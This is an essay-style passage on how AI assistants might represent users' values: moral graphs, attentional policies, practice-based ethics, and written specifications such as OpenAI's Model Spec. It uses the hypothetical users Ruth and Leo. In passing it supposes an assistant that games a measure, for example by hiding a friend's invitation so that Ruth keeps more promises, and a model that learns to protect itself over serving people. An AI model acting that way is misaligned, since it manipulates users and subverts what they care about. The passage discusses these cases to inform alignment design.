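Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages by the links between them, to find the leading values in each context. If one participant judges value A wiser than value B and another judges value D wiser than A, the first vote also raises D's score. A simple count of votes for each value would not capture this effect.

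### The trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three divisive questions and discussed what ChatGPT should consider in answering it. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters of January 6th used.

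The chatbot helped 97% of participants reach a values card, including some who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". The process took a median of 15 minutes. The final graph had 85 distinct values and 100 edges. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the graph was fair.

These figures are high for discussions of such divisive subjects, but they measure satisfaction, not whether the cards were accurate or whether a model could follow them. The 89% also comes from a narrow question. Participants saw their own value beside two neighbouring ones, one that others had voted wiser and one they had voted less wise, and judged whether theirs was fairly placed. Edelman and colleagues later described the same result more broadly, as agreement that both the process and its output were fair.

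For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two 300-person studies of a method in which participants write and vote on short statements about how an AI should behave. The moral-graph process scored higher than this method on every question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy.

They also looked for signs that the graph ranks the values of people with expertise higher. In 60 conversations about abortion, participants mentioned having had or considered one. The value they expressed most often was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22% of these conversations. As more people took part, this value rose in the PageRank ordering but fell slightly in a ranking by direct votes. This is encouraging, but it is only one value in one scenario.

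Participants selected cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from other scenarios 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the cards apply to new situations, but cards so general that they suited almost any question could produce the same figures.

Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the votes on wisdom. Participants compared two values by reading a story GPT-4 wrote about an imaginary person who moved from one value to the other. The prompts led GPT-4 to present each move as a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have been voting partly on how persuasive the stories were.

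Participants in the trial also answered questions about how ChatGPT should act, which is different from how they want to live. A strict father could still want ChatGPT to encourage curiosity in other people's children. The interviews drew on participants' own choices, so the cards may also describe their ways of living, but the trial didn't test this.

### What has been trained since

Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model for later work. They suggested finding the moral context at each point in a conversation, looking up the leading value for it, and having people or a language model rate possible replies by how well each followed that value. Klingefjord promised a model, a dataset, an evaluation by crowd workers and an academic paper within four to six months in *Wise AI*, a grant proposal for the next stage. The grant's final report gives no results and refers readers to the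 institute's newsletter.

In 2024, the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a modified version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 with about eight billion parameters. To make the training data, the institute gathered harmful, heavy and exploratory questions, used a chain of prompts to identify what was important to attend to in each situation, and generated replies on that basis. The model tags parts of its replies with the name of an attentional policy. In the institute's example, a sentence about extreme sports carries a tag about feelings of being fully alive.

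The training data were synthetic, and the institute's description of the model doesn't mention the graph from the 500 Americans or report any evaluation. No paper accompanies the model. The tags may help a user see which value a reply is supposed to serve, but a model could learn to add a suitable tag without the value shaping the reply. The training therefore shows that a developer can get a model to include attentional policies in its output, but not that the model would treat Ruth or Leo any better.

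Klingefjord and colleagues expect their approach to be less prone to over-optimization, in which a system pursues a measure so hard that it no longer tracks what people care about. They argue that values are closer than preferences to what people care about, and that each value applies only in its own context. A sympathetic commenter on *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, a LessWrong post about their work, replied that heavily optimizing text for people's ratings on specific values would bring back the usual problems. This seems fair, since a model could learn to sound as if it were paying attention to the right things.

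### The case for thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman and colleagues, December 2025) places attentional policies in a larger family of *thick models of value*. These models include claims about what values and norms are, how they relate to one another, or what it would mean to improve them. The paper compares this structure to a grammar, which limits the form of a sentence but not its content. A preference ordering has few such limits and can record an addiction, an impulse purchase or social pressure as easily as a value.

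Economists have tried to fix this by excluding choices driven by addiction, or by correcting preferences for biases. Edelman and colleagues object that someone still has to decide what counts as a distorting influence, and that preferences can't settle this. The same problem arises when an interviewer decides which preferences to ask about. To find out whether Ruth has integrity, he might ask how she weighs truth against kindness, or whether she keeps promises under pressure. But he would know to ask these questions only if he already had some idea of what integrity is.

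They also argue that preferences misrepresent social practices. In some settings, a bow can express respect. A preference model has to treat the bow either as rewarding in itself or as a way to get some other benefit, and neither captures what the person means by it. Ruth's visit may be similar, if keeping her word is how she shows her father respect.

Someone who favours comprehensive outcomes could reply that a full enough description of the outcome can include all of this. Edelman and colleagues partly concede the point, since they argue that utility functions cannot represent a person's reasons "without impractically large state spaces". The disagreement is then more about what an engineer could build than about what a ranking can express in principle. The practical point still matters, because a theory of values would help engineers decide which features to ask about before a user does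 something they didn't expect.

Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, likewise questions the common assumption that an AI system aligned with people's preferences is also aligned with their values. But the faults of preferences don't show that thick models work. Edelman and colleagues list "Still mostly theoretical" and few implementations among the problems with their approach. They leave open whether values from structured interviews can reliably guide an assistant in ways that users would endorse, which is what Ruth and Leo need. A friendly reader on the Second Renaissance forum, in *Full-Stack Alignment Paper / Idea from Edelman, Lowe et al*, doubted that the work would do much for AI alignment and found it more interesting as a way to help groups agree.

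### Whether people can report their own values

Edelman admits that his method demands more introspection and articulacy than recording people's choices does, and that the answers are much harder to verify. But in Values-Based Data Science & Design, he considers attention itself observable, at least in theory. A careful observer in the supermarket could follow his eyes and see what he reaches for, but not why he attends to those things. Two shoppers may both pay attention to taste, one because life would seem poorer to her without the pleasure of good food, and the other because he is expecting fussy guests. To tell them apart, an interviewer has to rely largely on what they say.

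People may also give flattering answers. Few parents would admit to an interviewer that they would gladly send a clone to the school play, and some who would send one sincerely believe they wouldn't. Asking for particular occasions helps somewhat, because a person who can't remember a single chance to be open with a friend probably isn't looking for any. Klingefjord and colleagues make a similar argument for their cards, though only for participants who mean well. A fluent speaker could still build a convincing story from a few real episodes, while a shy person with the same value might struggle to give one. The trial didn't compare the cards with how their authors behaved.

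The interviewer may also influence the answers. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an early report on the trial, 71% of participants said the process clarified their thinking. This benefits them, but it makes it harder to tell whether a card records a value they already had or one they formed during the conversation.

A transcript that Klingefjord and colleagues published shows the risk. A Christian participant first called abortion murder, and the chatbot eventually offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted it for Christians, but objected that encouraging people to follow other religions would violate her own faith. The chatbot assured her that the card was personal and would not guide ChatGPT's interactions with all users, although the project's purpose was to build a shared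 target for a model. When it asked again, she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her and ended the interview. Her card may be more agreeable than her first answer, but it leaves out this condition, which she had insisted on three times.

### Whether spontaneity can be a policy of attention

In his interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Edelman suggested testing a format for values by checking that it can express things we already recognize as values and can't express things that aren't values. Leo's spontaneity is a difficult case because adopting a policy seems contrary to being spontaneous.

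The theory has a reasonable answer. It includes keeping things "full of surprise" among its examples of attentional policies, and such a policy settles what a person looks for without settling what he does. Leo's card might list invitations, roads that aren't on his map, and moments when a booking would close off an option. He can decide in January to notice such things and still not know in June where he will sleep. He also avoids the self-consciousness of looking for chances to be spontaneous, because he attends to the road and the poster for the dance.

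Two characters in Values-Based Data Science & Design suggest that this covers only part of spontaneity. Carla is vulnerable with her friends without thinking about it, so her vulnerability isn't an attentional policy. Brenda has a profound moment while watching a bird over her morning tea, but she doesn't know how to repeat it, so she can't make a policy of it. Edelman replies that other people will still need to attend to what Carla does automatically, and that Brenda will eventually learn to live by what she glimpsed. The first reply may help someone collecting values across a population, but it doesn't help an assistant that works for Carla. Some of Leo's best evenings, like Brenda's moment, may be good partly because he wasn't looking for them.

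Leo's way of travelling also depends on what he ignores, such as timetables, hotel reviews and the weather three towns ahead. A values card lists only what a person attends to. That may be enough for Leo himself, because watching the road leaves him little attention for hotel reviews. His assistant can watch the road and read every hotel review in the valley at the same time, so its model of him would also need to include what he would rather not know.

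## The view that people act within practices and not toward goals

Edelman designed his interview tests to separate values that people hold as a means from values that are part of living well. Peli Grietzer argues that many of the activities people care about most can't be divided cleanly in this way. In *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, February 2026), he considers someone who talks frankly with a close friend. She hopes the talk will bring them closer, so it isn't a ritual she performs for its own sake. But talking like this is much of what close friends do, so if it were only a means to closeness, it would be hard to say what was good about friendship.

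Grietzer answers that she is trying to take part well in something that continues. He calls this way of reasoning *eudaimonic rationality*, after Aristotle's word for an active, flourishing life, and he thinks it guides mathematicians and artists as well as friends. When he writes that rational people don't have goals, he means final goals that would justify everything else they do, so a mathematician can still want to finish a proof by Friday.

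### What makes something a practice

Grietzer defines a practice as a network of actions, dispositions to act, standards for judging actions, and resources, in which actions that do well by the standards tend to bring about more actions that do well by them. In a friendship, a frank talk is an action, and the habit of calling when something happens is a disposition. The friends' idea of what a good friend does provides the standards, and the trust they have built over years is a resource. A frank talk usually leaves the friends with more trust, which makes the next one easier. Sometimes it ends the friendship, but the definition requires only a reliable tendency.

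Taking out the bins has a standard too, but the standard comes from wanting a kitchen that doesn't smell, and doing it well this week does little for next week.

Grietzer's main example is research mathematics as the mathematician Terence Tao describes it. In *What is good mathematics?*, Tao lists 21 things the phrase could mean, including good problem-solving, exposition, taste and beauty. He observes that work that is good in one sense tends to lead to work that is good in the others. An elegant proof might suggest a better definition, the definition might make a stronger theorem possible, and someone might then find a clear way to teach that theorem. The best work belongs to a larger story of this kind, and mathematicians have a sense that a result is "on to something", though Tao doesn't think they can define that sense.

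For Grietzer, this tendency is part of what makes "good mathematics" a meaningful concept. He compares it to health. A tiger that is healthy now will probably be healthy in five minutes, partly because its health lets it hunt and heal. He grants that this is not a full definition, because a healthy human passes the same test.

If freedom reliably makes people richer and healthier, Grietzer also takes that as evidence that freedom is worth valuing in itself. This conclusion is unusual. A philosopher who wants a short list of final values may instead decide that freedom matters only as a means to wealth and health. When physicists defend quantum research by pointing to the technology it made possible, they are presenting the research as a thriving part of science, not saying that the technology is all it was good for. The person in Edelman's example who became more honest with her friends saw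 the benefits in the same way.

### Internal goods and activities without an end

Grietzer takes the term "practice" from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre imagines teaching a child chess by paying him in sweets, with extra sweets if he wins. As long as the child wants only sweets, he has every reason to cheat when he can get away with it. Once he cares about the analytical skill and strategic imagination that chess demands, cheating would not get him what he wants. Sweets are an *external good*, because he could get them in other ways. The skill and imagination are *internal goods*, because he can get them only by playing chess or something like it. MacIntyre thought only people with experience of the game could judge these internal goods. Company for Ruth's father is an external good, since a neighbour or a choir can provide it.

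Talbot Brewer, in *The Retrieval of Ethics* (2009), challenges the idea that all action aims to make the world fit some description. He points to activities whose value people understand only vaguely at first and come to understand better by doing them. Two people having a good conversation could not have said beforehand what it had to achieve. This is a problem for any assistant that asks for goals at the start. Before his first trip, Leo could not have explained what he would come to like about travelling without bookings, however honest and articulate he was.

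Kieran Setiya's *Midlife* (2017) distinguishes *telic* activities, which aim at an end point, such as walking home, from *atelic* ones, which don't, such as going for a walk. Completing a telic activity removes it from one's life, so someone who lives only for projects keeps using up what gives his life meaning. Leo's wandering is atelic, although he finishes travelling to the coast when he gets there. Being a daughter who keeps her word is also atelic, although Ruth completes a visit every Sunday evening.

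These ideas often, but not always, apply to the same activities. For example, chess has internal goods, but every game ends. A stroll has no end point, but it has hardly any standards.

People can still have a final end on this view. In a dissertation on Aristotelian ethics, Whitton argues that the final end of practical reasoning is virtuous activity, and not the possession of virtue or any other state of affairs. This seems a clearer way to put much of what Grietzer wants. An assistant would be right that Ruth has an aim, but wrong to treat it as a condition someone else could bring about.

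### Ruth's dutifulness as a practice

Ruth's actions include the visits and the phone calls when she is running late. She is disposed to hesitate before she says something and to remember it afterwards. By her standards, turning up is not enough, and she would be ashamed to spend the afternoon looking at her phone. Her resources include her free Sundays and her father's trust.

Keeping one promise well also makes it easier to keep others. Ruth's father stops ringing on Saturdays to check that she is coming, and he tells her about a fall he would otherwise have hidden. But people also ask more of someone reliable, so Ruth could end up with more promises than she can keep. A dutiful person has to learn when to say no. If Ruth learns this by being dutiful, as Brewer's account would suggest, she has corrected the standards of her practice by engaging in it.

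MacIntyre would probably have classified Ruth differently. He counted sustaining a household or a family as a practice, and honesty and justice as virtues that people need to obtain the goods of any practice. On his account, Ruth takes part in family life and her dutifulness is a quality she brings to it. Grietzer calls qualities like honesty and kindness *adverbial practices*, because people can do almost anything honestly or kindly. Someone devoted to kindness wants to be kind in future and wants others to be kind, but will seek this only by kind means. Grietzer's formula for this is "promote x x-ingly", and he applies it to art and romance as well as morality. Ruth could teach her nephew to keep his word by keeping hers to him, but she wouldn't do it by promising him a reward she didn't intend to give.

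This view accounts for Ruth's single reason for visiting better than Edelman's tests did. Within a practice of keeping promises, "I said I would" is a good reason, and she doesn't need to give others.

### Whether Tao's account splits in two

A sceptic could split Tao's account into a utility function that scores proofs, theorems and explanations, and a theory about which kinds of work produce more of them. Mathematicians would then be pursuing a goal and using the "larger story" as a guide to reaching it. Grietzer admits that such a split may be possible but calls it "artificial and misleading".

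Showing that the split is artificial doesn't settle whether mathematicians reason this way, and neither does showing that it is possible, since a utility function can redescribe any conduct. Grietzer has two better arguments. The first is that the split makes the larger story a tool for producing good proofs and theorems, whereas Tao treats the links between these as a hint that they are aspects of one kind of quality. The second is that Tao thinks what counts as good work should depend on the state of the field, and that mathematicians should keep debating it. A utility function written in 1900 would have left out qualities that mathematicians learned to value only later.

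The sceptic can let the function change as the field changes, but applying it would then require predicting what mathematicians will come to admire. For anyone who isn't omniscient, the best way to find that out is probably to do mathematics. The split is still usable as a description, but it loses most of its use as advice. Tao's text doesn't settle the dispute, since he also writes of "our common goal of greater mathematical progress and understanding". That sounds like the sceptic's view, although progress is not a state that mathematicians could reach and then stop.

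Recent developments in mathematics give the argument some practical support. According to *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026), Tao argued in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that the field is moving from a shortage of proofs to an overwhelming abundance. He warned that AI tools are especially vulnerable to Goodhart's law, by which a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. AI already generates proofs well and is quickly getting better at checking them, but people still have to explain results and work them into the literature. The paper adds that proofs probably became so dominant because they were the only way to check intuitions on a large scale, not because they were what made mathematics valuable. An assistant that counted Ruth's visits could make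 a similar mistake, because the count is a good sign of her dutifulness only while she herself decides when to go.

### What "promote kindness kindly" gives a system to compute

An earlier version of the argument appeared as a forum post, *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*. One commenter called the formula "meaningless, or tautological" and asked for a formal definition. The post's author pointed to a rule that also appears in the later essay. In symbols, the agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

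V(a) = f(x(a)) + g(E[X | a]),

where x(a) rates how kind, honest or dutiful the action is, X is the total rating of the agent's future actions, and E[X | a] is the total to expect after a. Both f and g have upper and lower limits, and those on g are closer together. The agent will therefore accept a slightly worse action now if it greatly improves its future conduct, but it will refuse a large sacrifice however much it would gain later.

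Suppose f, the score for the act, can contribute up to 10 points, and g, the score for the future, up to 3. Ruth has to swap shifts to keep her Sundays free to visit her father, and she gets a Sunday interview for a job that would let her keep many more promises. If she visits him as usual, she scores 10 for the act and 1 for the future, or 11. If she goes to the interview and leaves him waiting, she scores 2 and 3, or 5. If she rings him on Saturday to explain and comes two hours late, she scores 8.5 and 3, or 11.5. Under the rule, she should ring him. If she couldn't reach him, she should visit as usual, whereas someone who maximized the number of promises kept over her lifetime would leave him waiting.

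So the formula gives a system something to compute, and it differs from both an absolute ban and a plain total. But the post predicts that such values will be robust only if x is *self-promoting*, meaning that an action with more x reliably leads to more x later. Reckless driving is not self-promoting, because it tends to end in a crash or a suspended licence.

The commenter replied that more elaborate sentences can't remove circularity. The rule isn't circular once a system has the ratings, but it doesn't explain where they come from. Everything specific to Ruth is in the ratings of 8.5 for arriving two hours late after a phone call and 2 for leaving her father waiting. Grietzer reports no experiment, but he suggests starting with a model that rates actions, probably one based on a language model, and then using the trained system to build a better rater. Human experts would judge whether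 it had improved.

The rule also raises a question about what the kind person has in mind. Joe Carlsmith, writing about how to treat beings whose values differ from ours, describes niceness as responding directly to what others want. If someone doesn't want to be killed, that is itself a reason not to kill them. A person who helped a stranger in order to raise her own kindness score would not be responding directly to what the stranger wants. The forum post avoids this problem by offering the rule only as a description of behaviour. It doesn't assume that the agent represents any ratings to itself. But an assistant could then use the rule to predict what Ruth will do without knowing anything about why she does it.

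### Why a goal-based system might have the wrong form

Grietzer argues that there is a "type mismatch" between human flourishing and a system built to optimize end-states. Part of his argument is about how practices improve. Scientists normally try to spread what they think is true by submitting research to others' scrutiny. He cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's *On Fraud* for the claim that scientists who only wanted to maximize truth would also use bribery and propaganda. When people try to influence a practice only through good work, its standards filter out many of their mistakes. A system that acts directly on the result bypasses this filter and is likely to promote its own mistaken idea of kindness or science.

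He also thinks that totals such as "overall philosophical excellence" have little meaning outside the practice. A system that maximizes such a total would need to decide whether to fill the universe with copies of ancient Greece if Aristotle's philosophy is the best. A philosopher trying to write a good paper doesn't need to answer such questions, just as Ruth doesn't need to know whether keeping three hundred small promises would make her more dutiful than keeping three large ones.

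Suppose the assistant's file on Ruth now says "Ruth keeps her promises", which is true and matters to her, and the assistant tries to maximize how many she keeps. It could encourage her to make easy promises, and hide a friend's invitation that might tempt her to break one. No dutiful person would accept this way of promoting dutifulness. Correcting the file is therefore not enough if the assistant treats every entry as a quantity to increase.

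This criticism doesn't apply to all utility functions, since Grietzer's own rule is one. He defines the agents he is criticizing as those who value a whole history about the same whether or not they perform a given action, all else being equal. Someone who ranks Sen's comprehensive outcomes need not be such an agent. A ranking that gives great weight to how Ruth came to keep her promises would rule out hiding the invitation. The practice view is most convincing as a warning about standard objectives and the kind of reasoning an assistant uses on the user's behalf, and less convincing as proof that rankings can't represent Ruth.

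The view also does not describe everything people want. Someone with a toothache wants the pain to stop, and would be happy for it to stop during sleep. It can also be unclear which actions belong to a practice. Grietzer asks whether a mathematician is doing mathematics when she picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines, and his answer depends partly on separate practices that support the main one. Leo's assistant would face the same question about finding him a bed.

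### Standards from outside, and virtues for machines

A standard that comes from within an activity can be a bad one. *Situating "Ethics in Mathematics" as a Philosophy of Mathematics Ethics Education* (2022) objects that mathematicians' standards for good mathematics, including Tao's, mostly leave out its effects on society. It proposes that work should count as good only if it also avoids certain ethical faults. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) warns students that the pursuit of beauty can lead to harmful work. An activity can also sustain itself without being good. In a feud, each act of revenge gives the other family a reason for the next. Grietzer concedes that some forms of "anti-excellence" also spread themselves. He relies on kindness, honesty and the other adverbial practices to regulate the rest, so much of the view depends on whether those really work as practices.

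Others propose virtue-based approaches without giving up goals. In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) regard goal-directed behaviour as common ground between Aristotle and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They propose that machines learn virtues from experience and by imitating people of good character. The forum post *Aligning to Virtues* includes dutifulness among the virtues an AI could have, but acknowledges that virtues leave an AI more room for judgement and make it harder to tell whether training has worked.

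These proposals concern the machine's character, and a dutiful assistant could still misunderstand Ruth's duties. One reader who replied to Grietzer's essay on The Gradient's newsletter page doubted that human virtues come naturally to machines. If a machine's nature is to optimize, the reader wrote, the formula becomes "optimize optimization optimally". This is a serious objection to the claim that AI systems would easily acquire such values, but it does not affect the account of Ruth, because her assistant needs to recognize a practice in her life whether or not it has one of its own.

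### Whether Leo can be good at spontaneity

Spontaneity fits the definition only if people can do it well or badly. Improvising musicians plainly can. They listen to one another, and a player who ignores the others is not more spontaneous for it. Leo has similar standards. He thinks it is a poor sort of spontaneity to miss the last bus when a friend is waiting at the other end, or to turn down every invitation because he might get a better one. His good evenings also lead to more of them, because he meets people and has learned to pack lightly and ask strangers for a bed.

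The two-part rule describes some of his choices well. He buys a rail pass because this small piece of planning makes many unplanned journeys possible. He wouldn't consider booking two weeks of hotels to save energy for a wilder third week, because that would give up too much now.

But Leo might deny that he is trying to be good at this. He enjoys it partly because nobody is judging how well he does it, and some of his whims, such as getting off a train because he liked the name of the station, follow no standard that he or anyone else could state. Setiya's account may suit him better, since wandering can have no end point without being something to excel at. If Leo does have standards, they are easier to see in his judgments about particular evenings than in a rule. For example, he knows at once that the detour to the village was in the spirit of the trip and that sleeping in a bus shelter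 to prove a point was not.

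## The view that language models can learn ways of living from words and examples

Someone who favours representing values as text would write Leo's judgements about the village and the bus shelter into his profile, add a sentence such as "he likes to decide on the day", and leave the rest to a language model. On this view, Leo's assistant can understand how he travels without a theory of value, just as his friends do.

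### The case for doing without a theory

Every theory so far has trouble with some part of how Leo travels, such as preferring not to hear the weather forecast or getting off a train because he liked the station's name. Anyone can write "don't tell him the weather more than a day ahead" in ordinary language without first deciding whether this is a preference, a policy of attention or part of a practice.

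People have also long described how others behave. English has different words for people who are dutiful, dependable, rigid or obliging, and language models are trained on novels, obituaries and advice columns that use these words and describe what such people did. If Ruth's file calls her dutiful, a model can therefore infer that she would probably ring if she were running late, even if the file doesn't mention it.

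Text can also include the reasons missing from Ruth's list of outcomes. Given the note "she wants her father to be able to count on her", a model could work out that on the day of the flood, an early phone call matters more than the video link.

Anthropic relies on reasons in this way when it trains its own models. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes a text that explains the company's intentions at length. Askell and colleagues currently think that judgement, together with a few well-understood rules, generalizes better than rules imposed without explanation. They worry, for instance, that a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the person, could learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the people it talks to. This view concerns how a model learns its own conduct in training, so it supports writing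 reasons into a user's profile only by analogy.

### What one sentence leaves the model to infer

Suppose Leo asks for a plan for a ten-day mountain trip that ends with a ferry home on a Friday, and his profile contains only "he likes to decide on the day". The model has to infer which decisions he means. He probably means where to sleep and which routes to take, but probably not the ferry if it sails once a week and sells out.

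The model also has to infer why he likes deciding late. Rooms with free cancellation would suit him if he only dislikes being tied down, but not if he enjoys choosing, because every evening would start with a choice someone had already made for him.

A plan for Leo should give him useful information without setting out each day, which would go against the sentence. A friend would probably tell him which valleys have several places to stay, when the last buses leave, and that the only hut on the high pass fills up weeks ahead. Leo can't sleep in that hut if he waits until the day to decide, so the friend would mention it once and let him choose. The friend also wouldn't ask him twenty questions about his evenings, since answering them would amount to planning the trip.

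Finally, the model must judge where the sentence stops applying. If Leo asks next month for help getting to a 9 a.m. job interview, the sentence is a poor reason to leave his choice of hotel open.

A capable model can plausibly draw all these inferences. But another man's profile might contain the same sentence because his employer posts shifts late, and he would be delighted with the refundable rooms. Adding "so that he can follow up what people tell him on the way" would distinguish the first man from the second.

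### What developers tell their models about users

The largest developers already describe in prose how a model should interpret what people want. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is that company's account of how its models should behave. In the version of October 2025, OpenAI tells the model to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, using context, background knowledge and the user's history where it has them. The model should also consider goals and preferences that the user hasn't stated. (The revision that OpenAI announced two months later, in OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), added principles for users aged 13 to 17.)

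When a request is ambiguous, the model should generally assume that the user's goals and preferences resemble those of "an average, reasonable human being", so that it doesn't ask trivial questions. It should also assume a weak preference for self-actualization, kindness, truth and human flourishing, unless there is evidence against it. These assumptions amount to a small theory of what people value, and the document otherwise doesn't use one.

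The average traveller wants to know where he will sleep, so Leo's sentence has to override a default assumption. OpenAI makes this fairly easy, because users can override its lowest-ranking defaults, called guidelines, by implication. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate also permits it to swear. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) contrasts guidelines with defaults such as truthfulness, which only an explicit instruction can change. An assumption that travellers book ahead would presumably be a guideline.

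OpenAI is stricter about how a model acts than about how it interprets a user. If a user is having difficulties with a colleague, the model may suggest what to say but must never message the colleague on its own initiative. Under the same rule, Ruth's assistant would have to ask before contacting the neighbour. It did ask, so the rule would not have prevented it from misunderstanding her and making the offer.

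For longer tasks, OpenAI wants the model and the user to agree on a *scope of autonomy* that sets out which parts of the task the model may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it must stop and check. In its example, a user asks for a business trip to London to be booked. Before starting, the assistant lists the flights, three nights in a hotel near the meetings, a budget of $4,000 and a promise to complete all reservations within 24 hours, and asks for corrections. If Leo's assistant did this, he could at least object in time. But every item on such a list concerns what the assistant will obtain, at what cost and by when. OpenAI's sample record for storing a scope has fields for permitted tools, latest time, maximum cost and constraints on tools, so Leo's way of travelling would have to go in the free text for additional details.

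OpenAI also tells the model to prefer steps that are easy to reverse when a user's goals or values are unclear. This sensibly protects against deleted files and wasted money. But in Leo's case it would steer the model towards rooms with free cancellation, which look reasonable but are the wrong choice for him.

Anthropic's approach leaves more to judgement. Askell and colleagues want Claude to notice, among other things, the standards that users wouldn't mention even if asked about their final goals. A programmer, for example, probably doesn't want the code back in a different language. When Leo asks for an itinerary, "leave the nights open" could be such a standard, so his manner fits this approach more naturally there than in a conversation where he asks for nothing. Askell and colleagues also warn Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tell it to ask when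 a request is genuinely ambiguous. They don't specify how much evidence of a person's manner Claude needs before acting on it.

Models follow written guidance of this sort more often than not. In tests published in March 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. A small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer policies. OpenAI also ran these tests itself, on a long document that dozens of its staff helped write and that it trains its models to follow. Leo's profile is one line long, and no one has trained the model on it. Yang and Liu's small study of standing standards is closer to his situation, and they found a modest gain from giving models the earlier conversation.

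### User profiles and memory

A company's document describes users in general. An assistant usually gets its information about Leo in particular from custom instructions, which he writes, and from memory, which is a set of notes the software saves from earlier conversations. OpenAI mentions both only as product features, outside the Model Spec. The software typically puts this text into the prompt, so the model interprets it again in every conversation, but the model itself doesn't change.

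Software with a memory can record facts about people more easily than how they behave. When Ruth mentions that her father plays chess, the software can save that from a single message. She is less likely to say that she is dutiful, so the software would need to connect a remark about a birthday in May, an apology to a colleague in July and a refused invitation in September. Even within one conversation, it may not have all of them available. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT shortens conversations that grow too long, keeping the newest and most relevant parts, and users may not know which parts the model still has access to. A promise from March would not be among the newest parts, and the system will treat it as relevant only if it has already learned what promises mean to Ruth.

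The notes can also record the assistant's influence as if it were the user's character. Suppose Leo is tired and accepts a room that his assistant suggests. After the third time, the software saves "prefers to book ahead" and starts suggesting rooms earlier. Edelman and colleagues point out that after long exchanges it becomes hard to tell what users would have reported themselves from what the model suggested and they simply accepted. It would help to mark whether Leo volunteered each preference, acted on it unprompted or only agreed to a suggestion. This wouldn't deal with notes that are no longer true.

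### Vague words and conflicting sentences

Edelman and colleagues classify both the Model Spec and Anthropic's earlier method of training on written principles as "values as text." They grant that language models are remarkably good at interpreting such text, but object that nothing in the text makes the interpretation reliable.

In their example, a developer has told a model to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could decide that helping means giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the concepts without giving the answers. The instruction "Be helpful" doesn't relate helpfulness to learning, integrity or the student's freedom to choose, so the model has to decide again in each new case, and may decide differently.

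Ruth's profile could produce the same trouble with two sentences, "she keeps her word" and "she wants to rest more". After a hard week, the first is a reason to help her get to her father's, and the second is a reason to send the neighbour. Adding "family comes first" might settle the conflict, or it might lead the assistant to offer her help with her cousin's house move. Edelman and colleagues argue that one can't predict how a system will behave with three principles from how it behaves with two of them. When something goes wrong, developers also struggle to tell which word the model misread, so they add corrections whose effects they can't foresee.

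Edelman and colleagues don't extend this criticism to law, which is also written in words, because law has procedures for interpretation, precedents, and duties attached to roles. OpenAI could claim something similar for its Model Spec, which ranks instructions by who gave them and illustrates many of its principles with short examples of an acceptable and an unacceptable reply, usually for hard borderline cases. OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution together with its case law. The Spec therefore has more structure than Edelman and colleagues' label suggests.

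But most of this structure settles whose instruction prevails, and Ruth's conflict is between two things she said herself. OpenAI's rule for that case is that a later message replaces an earlier one from the same level if they conflict. Suppose Ruth promised in March to visit every Sunday, and on a bad Friday in October she writes "keep my Sundays free from now on". Under the rule, the model should follow Friday's message. Yet the point of a promise is that a later mood doesn't cancel it. OpenAI also tells the model to check with the user when an instruction seems out of line with what they want, which would help Ruth if the model noticed the problem. To notice it, the model would need an understanding of promises learned from its general training text.

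Defenders of text can say that general reading provides exactly this. Any friend who had heard about the promise would ask, "What about your dad?" Edelman and colleagues reply that clarifying questions only defer the difficulty, because a model with no account of what a value is can't tell when it has represented one adequately. This is a fair worry about a system that must behave consistently for millions of people and pass an audit. It is less troubling for Ruth's assistant, because she can answer the question about her father in a sentence and correct the assistant next time if it drew the wrong lesson.

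A values card, the proposed alternative, is also text that a language model has to interpret. The model must still work out what counts as a "moment when it would be easy to let him down quietly". But the card's list leaves room for fewer readings than the single word "dutiful", which is an advantage. A well-written paragraph about Ruth could include the same details, but nothing in the paragraph format would prompt anyone to write them.

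A more intelligent model still can't work out what is missing from both the words and the examples. OpenAI observes that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers have objective criteria, but that it doesn't determine which trade-offs to make between values. However well a model understands "Ruth keeps her word", it can't know whether she would leave her father's early for a friend's fortieth birthday unless she tells it or it sees what she does.

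Borderline examples are an easy way to convey this. Leo's profile could pair the village with the bus shelter, and Ruth's could list ringing ahead and arriving late as acceptable and sending someone else as unacceptable. Such a pair can still mislead a model that picks up on a surface feature of the examples. The Deep Value Benchmark measures this failure.

### Learning by imitation

An assistant could also rely on examples alone and copy what the person does. In *imitation learning*, engineers record pairs of situations and actions, and fit a policy that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. In the simplest version, called behavioural cloning, the fitted policy π is the one that maximizes

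log π(a₁ | s₁) + log π(a₂ | s₂) + … + log π(a_T | s_T),

where π(a | s) is the chance the policy gives to action a in situation s. If Leo accepted four out of five lifts to places he had never heard of, the policy will accept about four in five. Imitation doesn't infer a reward from his choices, so it needs no assumption about whether he is pursuing an outcome, following a rule or taking part in a practice.

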